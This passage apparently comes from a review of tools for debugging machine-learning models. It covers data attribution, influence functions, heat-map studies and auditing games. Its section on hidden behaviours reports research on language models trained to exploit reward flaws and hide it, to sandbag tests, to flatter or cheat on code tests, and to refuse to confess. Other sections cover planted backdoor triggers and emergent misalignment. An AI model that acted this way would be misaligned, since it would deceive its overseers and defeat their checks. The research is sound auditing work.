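Xiao and Aranguri start from an observed change in behaviour instead of a named trait. Before OLMo 2 trained on the 378,341 pairs, it refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". For one such prompt p, let r₀ be the earlier model's response and r₁ the later model's. The researchers ran both responses through the earlier model and took the difference in average activations:

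v = h(p, r₁) − h(p, r₀)

For each training pair d, they calculated the corresponding difference between the response marked as better, r⁺, and the other one, r⁻:

v_d = h(p_d, r⁺) − h(p_d, r⁻)

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of v and v_d. If the "better" response complies with a harmful request and the other refuses, v_d should point in a similar direction to v, giving a high score. If the refusal is correctly labelled "better", the score should be negative. To reduce the effect of any single prompt, the researchers averaged v over 150 prompts that showed the behaviour.

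Activations can also show what changed between two models when nobody has specified a behaviour to look for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracted a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations afterwards. An AI agent given these differences worked out what the fine-tuning was for, even when the differences also reflected the earlier training that had made the model a chatbot. This method finds the subject of the training data but does not score individual examples. It may also work less well for ordinary training, which covers many subjects.

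An LLM judge, a language model that scores texts against a written rubric, needs no access to activations. A developer might ask it to rate how sycophantic a response is from 0 to 100. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses such a judge to measure traits in fine-tuned models, and averages the scores the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 80 and 0.4 to a score of 90, the result is 84. Averaging makes finer distinctions than taking the most likely score.

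Judges are easy to use, and a person can check a rating by reading the text, but judges can make mistakes that matter for debugging. The pairs that trained OLMo 2 to comply came from an automated process in which GPT-4o graded responses and the one with the highest score counted as "better". A similar judge with a similar rubric might approve the same pairs.

Xiao and Aranguri estimate that scoring all the pairs with their vector cost $30 in computing, not counting the cost of constructing it, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge. At the judge's price per pair, rating the 11 billion chunks in Steerling's index would cost about $14.5 million.

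### Resemblance and cause

The main objection to these searches and scores is that a training example can resemble a model's answer without having caused it. If 10,000 documents explain how to calculate a percentage, the one most similar to the answer may have made no difference, since the model would have learned the method from the other 9,999. Searching for similar texts can also miss the examples that did cause the behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A developer who searched the training data for texts resembling those answers would be unlikely to find the code.

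Comparing activations may help with emergent misalignment, because insecure code and a villain's speech could activate some of the same features in the model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identifies features that differ between an ordinary model and a misaligned one, and confirms that some control the misalignment by changing them. The models' developers have not published their pretraining data, so the researchers searched an open collection instead. The documents in it that activate these features most include many stories about villains and domination. This shows what kind of text activates the features, but not that the models learned the features from these documents.

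Defenders reply that a search only has to produce a shortlist, which the developer can then test by retraining. Xiao and Aranguri removed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the total, and retrained the model, and the harmful behaviour fell by more than half. *Concept Influence* also checks its rankings by retraining. This reply is strong for fine-tuning, where the datasets are small enough to train on again. Hardly anyone can afford to repeat pretraining on trillions of tokens, so search results there remain suggestions about where the model might have learned something.

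A developer doesn't need a causal test to justify correcting a wrong label or removing a test question from the training data, because both are faults whether or not they caused the error under investigation. A causal test matters when the developer has time to correct only some of the faults, or when the examples responsible look normal, like the four children's records in Koh and Liang's experiment.

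## Which tools find faults that nobody was looking for

A developer can test whether a network relies on a hospital tag by covering the tag and running the network again, but only if they already suspect the tag. Many of the faults described so far were found because somebody happened to notice something odd, like the radiologist who saw that the missed cases of collapsed lung had no chest drain. To find out which tools help people who have no suspicion, researchers plant a fault in a model, give the model to people who don't know about the fault, and count how often they find it.

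### Four planted bugs

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted four bugs in image classifiers and tried 15 feature attribution methods on them, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and an approximation of Shapley values.

The researchers planted a spurious feature by putting every bird in the training data against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without any animal. The researchers then compared each method's heat maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, using an index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Two methods scored below 0.08, but thirteen scored between 0.44 and 0.70, so most of the maps highlighted the background.

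Heat maps were of little use for finding wrong labels. Researchers flipped a tenth of the training labels, then compared the heat map for a mislabelled image with the map for the same image from a network trained with the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a person would see little difference between the two maps.

To imitate a coding error, the researchers reset a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting from the top. Maps from several methods hardly changed, including those from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique that exposed the source tags on the horse photographs. The researchers also gave networks kinds of images that were absent from their training data, such as pictures of clothing for a network trained on handwritten digits. Many of the maps looked like those from a network trained on clothing, although for most methods the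 two networks' maps ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders.

In these tests, the researchers knew the fault and could choose the comparison that would reveal it. They also ran a study closer to ordinary debugging, in which 54 people played quality testers at a company selling animal classifiers. Participants looked at photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. A sound model got a median rating of 3 or 4, depending on the attribution method, and a model trained on wrong labels got 1 or 2. But participants said they rejected the model trained on wrong labels mainly because its predictions were wrong, and they gave the same reason for rejecting the model with reset weights and the model tested on unfamiliar breeds.

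Participants were less sure about the model that relied on the background. Its median ratings were 2 or 3, and some people still recommended it, although most said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Heat maps are most needed for this kind of fault, because the model's predictions may give no warning. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that people can often see when a dog's breed is wrong. People might rely less on predictions in a field they don't know.

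### A spurious feature unknown to the user

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then studied users who did not know what the spurious feature was. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. To check that a network relied on the feature, they measured

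spurious score = P(answer is j with the feature | answer is not j without it)

where j is the class that had the feature in training. They called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 and sound if its score was below 0.1 for every feature and class.

The researchers tested heat maps, influence functions and TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. When they looked for the tag or the stripes in images that contained them, heat maps and TCAV showed that the network relied on these features, but both methods did worse on the blur.

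To imitate a user who doesn't know about the feature, the researchers used only images without it and compared explanations from the faulty network with those from a sound one. With TCAV, they could not tell the two networks apart statistically. The heat map results are harder to interpret. On hand X-rays, with a faulty network that relied on the tag, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for a fourth. The researchers class scores between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so the maps from three of the methods did change. But a developer would not normally have a sound copy of the network for comparison, and so couldn't tell that the maps had changed.

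Heat maps also gave false positives. When the researchers added the tag to an image and gave it to a network that did not use the tag, the maps still partly highlighted the tag.

Two hundred people then rated models for deployment on the same scale from 1 to 5. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious features and did not warn the others. These were the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
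|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, people who saw any explanation rated it 3 and people who saw none rated it 4, so explanations made people more doubtful. People who saw influential training images gave every model a 3, which suggests that the images did not help them tell a faulty model from a sound one.

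The explanations may still contain information that people cannot see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a classifier. For each spurious feature, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 140 of these networks, then had to tell which of the other 60 were faulty. Guessing would be right half the time. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time when given heat maps and 80% to 89% when given influential training images, the explanations that had helped people least.

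Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity index. In their test, an ideal heat map scored 0.991 and random noise scored 0.996 on the comparison that uses images without the feature. This is a fair objection to the index, but it does not affect the ratings from the 200 participants. The classifier had also learned from 70 networks with exactly the same fault, an advantage that a developer would lack.

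### From a slice to a correct hypothesis

After a slice discovery algorithm returns a group of inputs, a person still has to work out what the inputs share. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people get this right. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and, without planting any faults, studied the errors it made on five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

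Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices. Some came from Domino, some came from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and the rest were a baseline of random collections of photographs in which the network had missed the object. For each slice, the students saw the top 20 photographs and described a group on which they thought the network did badly. This gave 180 hypotheses.

The researchers then searched for other photographs that matched each description and measured

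gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on photographs that match the description

They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was at least 20 percentage points. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the hypotheses, and 70 of these (51%) were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Many of the 44 untested hypotheses were probably about rare groups, which ordinary testing is also likely to miss, so these percentages may not apply to them.

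A slice could mislead someone if the algorithm picks out mostly failures from a group on which the network's performance is ordinary. Suppose a network detects 70% of all giraffes and also 70% of the 200 giraffes behind fences, missing 60 of them. A slice discovery algorithm looks for similar photographs with many errors, so it might return 18 of those misses and two successes. The network's accuracy on this slice is 10%, and anyone looking at it would conclude that fences cause the problem, even though the network does no worse on fenced giraffes than on others.

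A clear common theme among a slice's photographs is weak evidence that a hypothesis is right. In Johnson's study, when at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms.

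A developer can check a hypothesis with Yang and colleagues' tool, SemSlicer. For the fenced giraffes, it should return both the 140 successes and the 60 misses.

### Searching with queries alone

When a model has few inputs, an auditor may be able to find its faults just by requesting predictions. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial. The models used 25 facts about each patient to predict either death alone or the combined outcome of death or dependency. The researchers then made 24 faulty copies. Some underestimated the risk for a particular subgroup, so that a risk of 50% would become 27%. Others treated a known risk factor as protective, or had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

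OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra examined each model three times. It could submit made-up patients and analyse the predictions, but it could not see the model's weights. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, and the three failures all involved the same one of the 24 faults. The researchers did not mention planted faults in the prompt, but they asked for the same three kinds of problem that they had planted. Astra therefore had more guidance than a searcher with no idea what to look for.

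Of the 1,089 Astra reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failures described a real jump in risk that was too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that was not in the model. Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program to look for the three kinds of fault, and it found all 24. A developer who can list the possible faults in advance may not need a language model to search for them.

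Access to weights made little difference to how well Astra described models. For the two sound neural networks, its descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation in predictions with the weights and 94.7% without them.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

A language model accepts any text, so nobody can explore its inputs as thoroughly as those of a model that takes 25 facts about a patient. In auditing games, researchers plant a behaviour in a language model and test whether blinded teams can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another game, querying the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests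 of ability.

Four teams are too few to separate the effect of their tools from their members' skill, and a team cannot repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half of them.

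The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
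| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first few words of the model's answer. None of these techniques improved on chat alone unless a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. Left to itself, the investigator often didn't use the techniques it had. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

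Tools that read or change activations, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, helped less. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training, the investigator succeeded almost four percentage points less often with these tools than without them.

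Some tools helped much more with particular models than their averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 each with prefilling or text completion and a helper.

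A tool can supply a good clue that the investigator fails to use. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Lindsey and colleagues had expected interpretability to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses. Here the investigator did not form the hypothesis that the features pointed to, though a more capable investigator might have. Steering towards honesty was actively harmful, because the models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator pursued them.

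### Planted and natural faults

In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues suggested that the early failures concerned particular methods, and that TCAV and influence functions might suit debugging better than heat maps. When the 2022 study tested both, neither led unwarned users to reject a faulty model. In response, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) develops a method that adds outside knowledge a heat map cannot supply. It starts with a small set of examples on which an expert has marked the right answer and the features that should matter.

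The reply is still somewhat persuasive, because none of these experiments tested every promising method. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag by clustering thousands of heat maps, whereas participants in the studies by Adebayo and colleagues looked at a few maps at a time. AuditBench did not include attribution graphs.

A second reply is that planted faults differ from natural ones. Planted faults may be easier to find, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the success of interpretability on such models depends strongly on how researchers trained them. AuditBench supports this, since average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. Planted faults may also be harder to find, because researchers train the models to hide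 them. Nobody had trained GPT-4o to hide its flattery, and the investigator in AuditBench reliably identified flattery through chat alone.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at faults that nobody had planted. They ran several models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named max and min. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers the function would return. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, leaving the arithmetic unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the names had apparently misled the model.

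The researchers next tested whether tools that read activations could help another language model predict which edits would change a behaviour. They tried sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

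This result casts doubt on whether success with planted faults carries over to natural ones, but it does not test discovery directly, because the predictor was given the behaviour and the proposed cause. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded tools that change activations, such as switching off the Bible-verse neurons, because a predictor could have used them to approximate the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

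### What each view can claim

The strongest results here support better measurement, as long as measurement includes inventing new inputs and following up surprising answers. Queries exposed nearly all the faults in the stroke models, and the three most successful tools in AuditBench needed no access to activations. A fixed test set with the same backgrounds would have missed the fault in the network that learned sky and bamboo. People also formed better hypotheses from slice discovery than from random errors, but more than a quarter of the testable hypotheses from Domino were wrong.

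Advocates of inspecting a model's computation can claim that their tools confirm suspicions about visible features and sometimes suggest where to look, but the experiments do not show that the tools find unknown faults more often than well-designed queries do. A developer with access to the weights might still use both methods, since each found some behaviours that chat alone missed.

There is less evidence that training data attribution helps discover faults. Influential images did not help people recognise a faulty network, even though a classifier could extract much information from them. In Koh and Liang's experiment with the four children, the search began from a prediction already known to be wrong, which is an easier problem.

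AuditBench offers only indirect support for reading the training data, because its investigator never had access to the training examples. One of its models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No tool that used activations helped the investigator find this. The investigator succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with a helper and user sampling, which asks the model to write as a user. This worked because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, reproducing a pattern from its training conversations. A developer with those conversations could have looked for the pattern there.

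## Whether attribution scores name the examples that matter

Once a developer knows about a fault, they can use training data attribution for the easier task of finding the training examples that caused it. They can judge an attribution score by whether it predicts the effect of retraining without an example, or by whether it finds the documents that taught the model a particular fact. Either way, it should do better than a plain text search, which takes far less compute. Methods that do well by one of these standards often do badly by another.

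### Predicting what retraining would do

Koh and Liang's estimates matched retraining closely, but their neural network had only 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks on datasets from Iris, a small table of flower measurements, up to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks, often wrong for deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the test input and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small.

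In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) went back over the earlier experiments and considered the cause of the fragility still unexplained. They examined both influence functions and the procedures researchers use to check them.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence functions estimate something other than the result of retraining. The quantity is the proximal Bregman response function, which Grosse and colleagues later used to check EK-FAC. Suppose training stopped at parameters θˢ, short of the minimum. To find the response to removing example z, we look for the parameters θ that minimise

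(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θˢ)) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖² − (1/n) L(z, θ)

The first term penalises any change in the model's outputs on the training data. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far one output is from another and is zero when they are the same. The second term penalises changes to the parameters, and the third pushes the model to do worse on z. The model therefore stays near its present state except where forgetting z requires a change, whereas retraining could take it far from that state.

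The five values used earlier show the difference. Let each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 occur 1,000 times, so that the mean is 4, and suppose training started at θ = 0 and stopped at θ = 3. If we remove a single 10 and leave out the penalty λ, the possible answers are:

| Quantity | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.0014 |
| Proximal Bregman response | −0.0014 |
| Retraining from 0 for the same number of steps | −0.0009 |
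| Continuing to the minimum without that 10 | +0.9988 |

The influence function agrees with the response function but not with either kind of retraining. The last figure has the opposite sign because it mostly reflects the unfinished training.

This answer justifies the mathematics more than the application. A developer about to delete an example wants to know what the next training run will produce, and the response function doesn't predict that.

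Retraining is also a noisy test of attribution scores, because two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should therefore predict how the distribution of outputs over many runs depends on the data.

Suppose the probability that a model gives to an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that removing one example lowers the average by half a point. A developer would need 800 runs with the example and 800 without it to measure that effect with a standard error of a quarter of a point. With only one run of each, even a perfect attribution method would appear to fail.

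An average can also hide an effect. Suppose that without a certain example, every run gives the answer a probability of about 50%. With the example, half the runs give it 90% and the other half 10%. The average is the same, but the example matters a great deal to anyone deploying one of these models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also look for examples like this. They derive influence functions as a limit of unrolling, the method that follows an example through later training steps, without assuming that the loss is convex. This gives influence functions a better theoretical basis for neural networks than Koh and Liang's derivation did, but it does not remove the noise from any particular retraining test.

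### Two copies of one example

As the copies A and B showed earlier, the leave-one-out effect understates the importance of duplicates. Influence functions understate it too. Take a model with one parameter θ that answers "yes" to a question with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

Its only training data on the question are two identical documents that say yes. Training minimises the cross-entropy on each copy plus a weight decay penalty of 0.005θ². The results for two copies, one copy and none are:

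| Copies in the training data | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98.0% |
| 1 | 96.6% |
| 0 | 50.0% |

Removing either copy alone lowers the probability by 1.4 points, which a developer would hardly notice, but removing both lowers it by 48 points. An influence function predicts a fall of 0.8 points for each copy and, because its predictions add up, 1.6 points for the pair. Estimating each copy's effect more accurately would not help much, since the true individual effects add up to only 2.8 points.

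Each copy seems unimportant because its gradient is small. The slope of the cross-entropy on a copy has size 1 − p, which is 0.02 when p is 98%.

Exact copies are easy to find and merge, but a large text collection also contains the same facts in different words. Dozens of articles may say that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Removing any one of them would have almost no effect, even if those articles were the model's only source for the fact.

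### Attribution against text search

Fact tracing tests whether a method ranks the training documents that state a fact the model knows above other documents. Researchers can check the result by reading the documents, without retraining the model. Text search methods such as BM25 have often done better than attribution methods. Sindlinger and colleagues recount that in 2022 Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on facts it had not known, and that BM25 retrieved the supporting examples better than TracIn or embedding similarity did. In 2025, Chang and colleagues found that BM25 also did better than TrackStar, an influence method that compresses gradients and scales them all to the same length. Another 2025 study applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and the documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

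BM25 has also lost some of these comparisons. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that the benchmarks differ in training data, queries and tasks all at once, so nobody can tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

Scoring retrieved examples by whether they state a fact also favours BM25, because the test counts those examples as correct whether or not they affected the model. The test is still useful to a developer who needs to correct a false claim everywhere it occurs.

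In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known negative result. They fine-tuned the roughly 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral and tested three influence methods, one without the Hessian. They compared these with representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how closely the model's activations on them match its activations on the test example.

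One task mixed 20 examples of compliance with harmful requests into a set of harmless examples, and the goal was to find the training example behind a harmful response. In other tasks, the goal was to find training examples that shared the test example's emotion, grammatical exercise, type of arithmetic or planted trigger. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example for Llama 2 came from the right category.

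| Task | Three influence methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5% to 95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1% to 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion, five classes | 26.7% to 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammatical exercise, ten classes | 14.0% to 39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98.0% to 99.0% | 100% |
| One planted trigger | 72.0% to 73.0% | 100% |
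| Five planted triggers | 26.0% to 42.6% | 100% |

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. Approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors, and it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has converged. The third reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, and a large change in parameters may barely alter the model's output.

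The result on harmful examples is the most serious. After fine-tuning on harmless data mixed with 20 harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on the harmless data alone. The harmful examples together clearly caused the change, yet the influence methods usually ranked a harmless example first.

The classification tasks are weaker evidence, because the researchers assumed that the most influential examples would share the test example's class. An example from a neighbouring class may do more to set the boundary between the two classes. The assumption also favours a method that looks for similar texts. The accuracy figures are also limited, because they count only the top-ranked example. For Mistral, with 8% harmful data, representation similarity put a harmful example first 96% of the time, but its top 20 contained only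 16% of the harmful examples, so a developer relying on those 20 to remove them all would have missed most of them.

### Planted facts and repeated documents

Yu and colleagues' Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) uses invented facts that could not have been in Qwen3.5-4B's pretraining data, so the model could only have learned them from the fine-tuning documents.

In the first task, each fact is a made-up function that returns the same made-up value for any number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, each 109 to 170 words long, in seven styles such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet and a set of software tests. The questions used numbers that did not appear in the documents and began with "The output of", a phrase the researchers had banned from the documents. In the second task, each fact is a rule that sends an object to one of two queues based on one property, such as whether a vehicle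 has stalled.

The researchers then changed one feature of the data at a time. In the main experiments, they taught models 50 facts and varied N, the number of documents about each fact, from 1 to 50. For rules, they started at 3 because models did not learn a rule from one document. In one version, they added distractors, which were single lines that copied the form of the question but described a different function. They measured the share of a fact's N documents that an attribution method ranked in its top N.

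With one document per function, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time and EK-FAC found it 70% of the time. With 50 documents per function, TRAK's recall fell below 10% and EK-FAC's fell to 45%. Every other gradient-based method stayed below 35% throughout. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. On the rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 32%. Increasing the number of facts had less effect than repeating each fact.

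BM25 did well throughout because the functions had unique names and the rules had distinctive words. Representation similarity did badly, although it had been almost perfect in the experiments of Li and colleagues. It can identify texts of the same type, but here all the documents about functions were of the same type, and the task was to find the ones about the right function.

The distractors may make the gradient methods look slightly worse than they are. Each distractor ended in the same answer as the fact it accompanied, so training on it may have made that answer a little more likely. If so, a method that ranked the distractor highly would be partly right.

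To find out why recall collapsed, Yu and colleagues scored each token of a document separately. Only a few tokens carried the fact, and averaging over the whole document diluted their scores. The loss made this worse. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

The loss on the right, the negative log-odds, has a gradient in the same direction as cross-entropy's but without the factor 1 − p. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99 for the token that states it, this factor is 0.01. For a token that is hard to predict, such as an arbitrary number with a p of 0.3, the factor is 0.7. Other things being equal, cross-entropy therefore gives the arbitrary number 70 times as much weight as the token that states the fact. More documents about a fact probably raise p further,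 which would explain part of the collapse.

The researchers made two changes. They calculated the gradients with the negative log-odds, and they averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The effect was largest for the simplest method, a plain product of gradients without a Hessian. With 50 documents per function and distractors, its recall was:

| Loss | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
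|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1% | 30% |
| Negative log-odds | 35% | 100% |

Averaged over all the datasets, the two changes together raised the recall of six methods by between 35 and 72 percentage points. In one document about a rule, cross-entropy had given the highest scores to the names of objects. Switching to negative log-odds gave the highest scores to the words for the outcome, and the document rose from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. The rules were still harder than the functions and worked best with more top tokens.

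Changing the loss also changes what the scores mean. In the example with two copies, cross-entropy gives each copy a small gradient because removing it would have little effect. The negative log-odds gradient has size 1 however well the model has learned the answer. Scores calculated from it no longer estimate the leave-one-out effect, which is tiny when 49 other documents say the same thing, but they are better suited to finding all 50 documents.

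If that is right, the new scores should also be better at choosing many documents to remove at once. Yu and colleagues tested this on FTRACE-TREX, an older fact-tracing benchmark, by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring the fall in factual accuracy. At the largest removal, using negative log-odds as the loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using negative log-odds and keeping only the top tokens increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the plain product of gradients. Nearly all of the increase came from the new loss. Keeping only the top tokens changed the result by at most six points in either direction, so its benefit may depend on how few of a document's tokens contain the evidence.

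The benchmark covers single-token answers from models fine-tuned on one task. A developer investigating a long response would also have to choose how many top tokens to keep, and would have no known answer to check that choice against.

### Training with and without a property

When a model is fine-tuned on invented facts, it is certain which examples taught it those facts, but the source is harder to identify in pretraining. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about the world, they trained one model on all the text and another on the text without any sentences that showed the property. They then kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences made the difference in these cases, so an influence function should identify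 those sentences.

Each grammatical test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one that differs by a word or two. For example, "I'm not playing anymore" is correct and "I'm playing anymore" is not, because "anymore" needs a negation. The largest model ranked the correct sentence higher in 86% of such pairs, but in 54% when its training data lacked the construction.

The filter had much less effect on facts. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and often sentences that mentioned only one. On facts that the data supported, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for a model trained on general text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% for one trained on Wikipedia. The models could evidently get many of these multiple-choice questions right without training on a sentence that stated the fact. This weakens the usual assumption in fact tracing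 that such a sentence must be the reason for the answer.

Sindlinger and colleagues scored each training sentence z by the difference between its influence on the correct sentence s⁺ and on the incorrect one s⁻:

I(z, s⁺) − I(z, s⁻)

This subtraction should cancel whatever the two sentences have in common and leave the effect of the property. On average, sentences with the property scored higher than the others for nearly every combination of method and property. But a developer reads the top of the list, and among the ten highest-ranked sentences, the share with the property reached 86% for quantifiers after "there", as in "There are few cars". It was at most 51% for "anymore" and similar words, 51% for a rule about word order in questions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% with the general collection and 26% with Wikipedia.

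BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, matched the best influence method on word order and did worse on everything else. The perfect score means little, because the two sentences in each pair differ only in a word such as "himself" or "herself", so searching for the right word is enough. The poor score on facts is partly due to subtracting the score for the incorrect statement from the score for the correct one. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel and only the country is left, so a sentence mentioning France alone scores about as well as one mentioning both Paris and France. BM25 improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement only.

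Many of the other highly ranked sentences had something to do with the property. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it shows that "his" goes with "boy", which may help a model choose "himself". For facts, 66% of the top ten from one method, K-FAC, mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, and 22% were fragments without a verb, such as a place name with a date, so the scores need to be read with care. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

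Retraining without such partly relevant sentences can show whether they affected the model. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested this for 15 grammatical phenomena. They ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence, set aside those that directly contained the phenomenon, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained the model with the same starting parameters and order of data.

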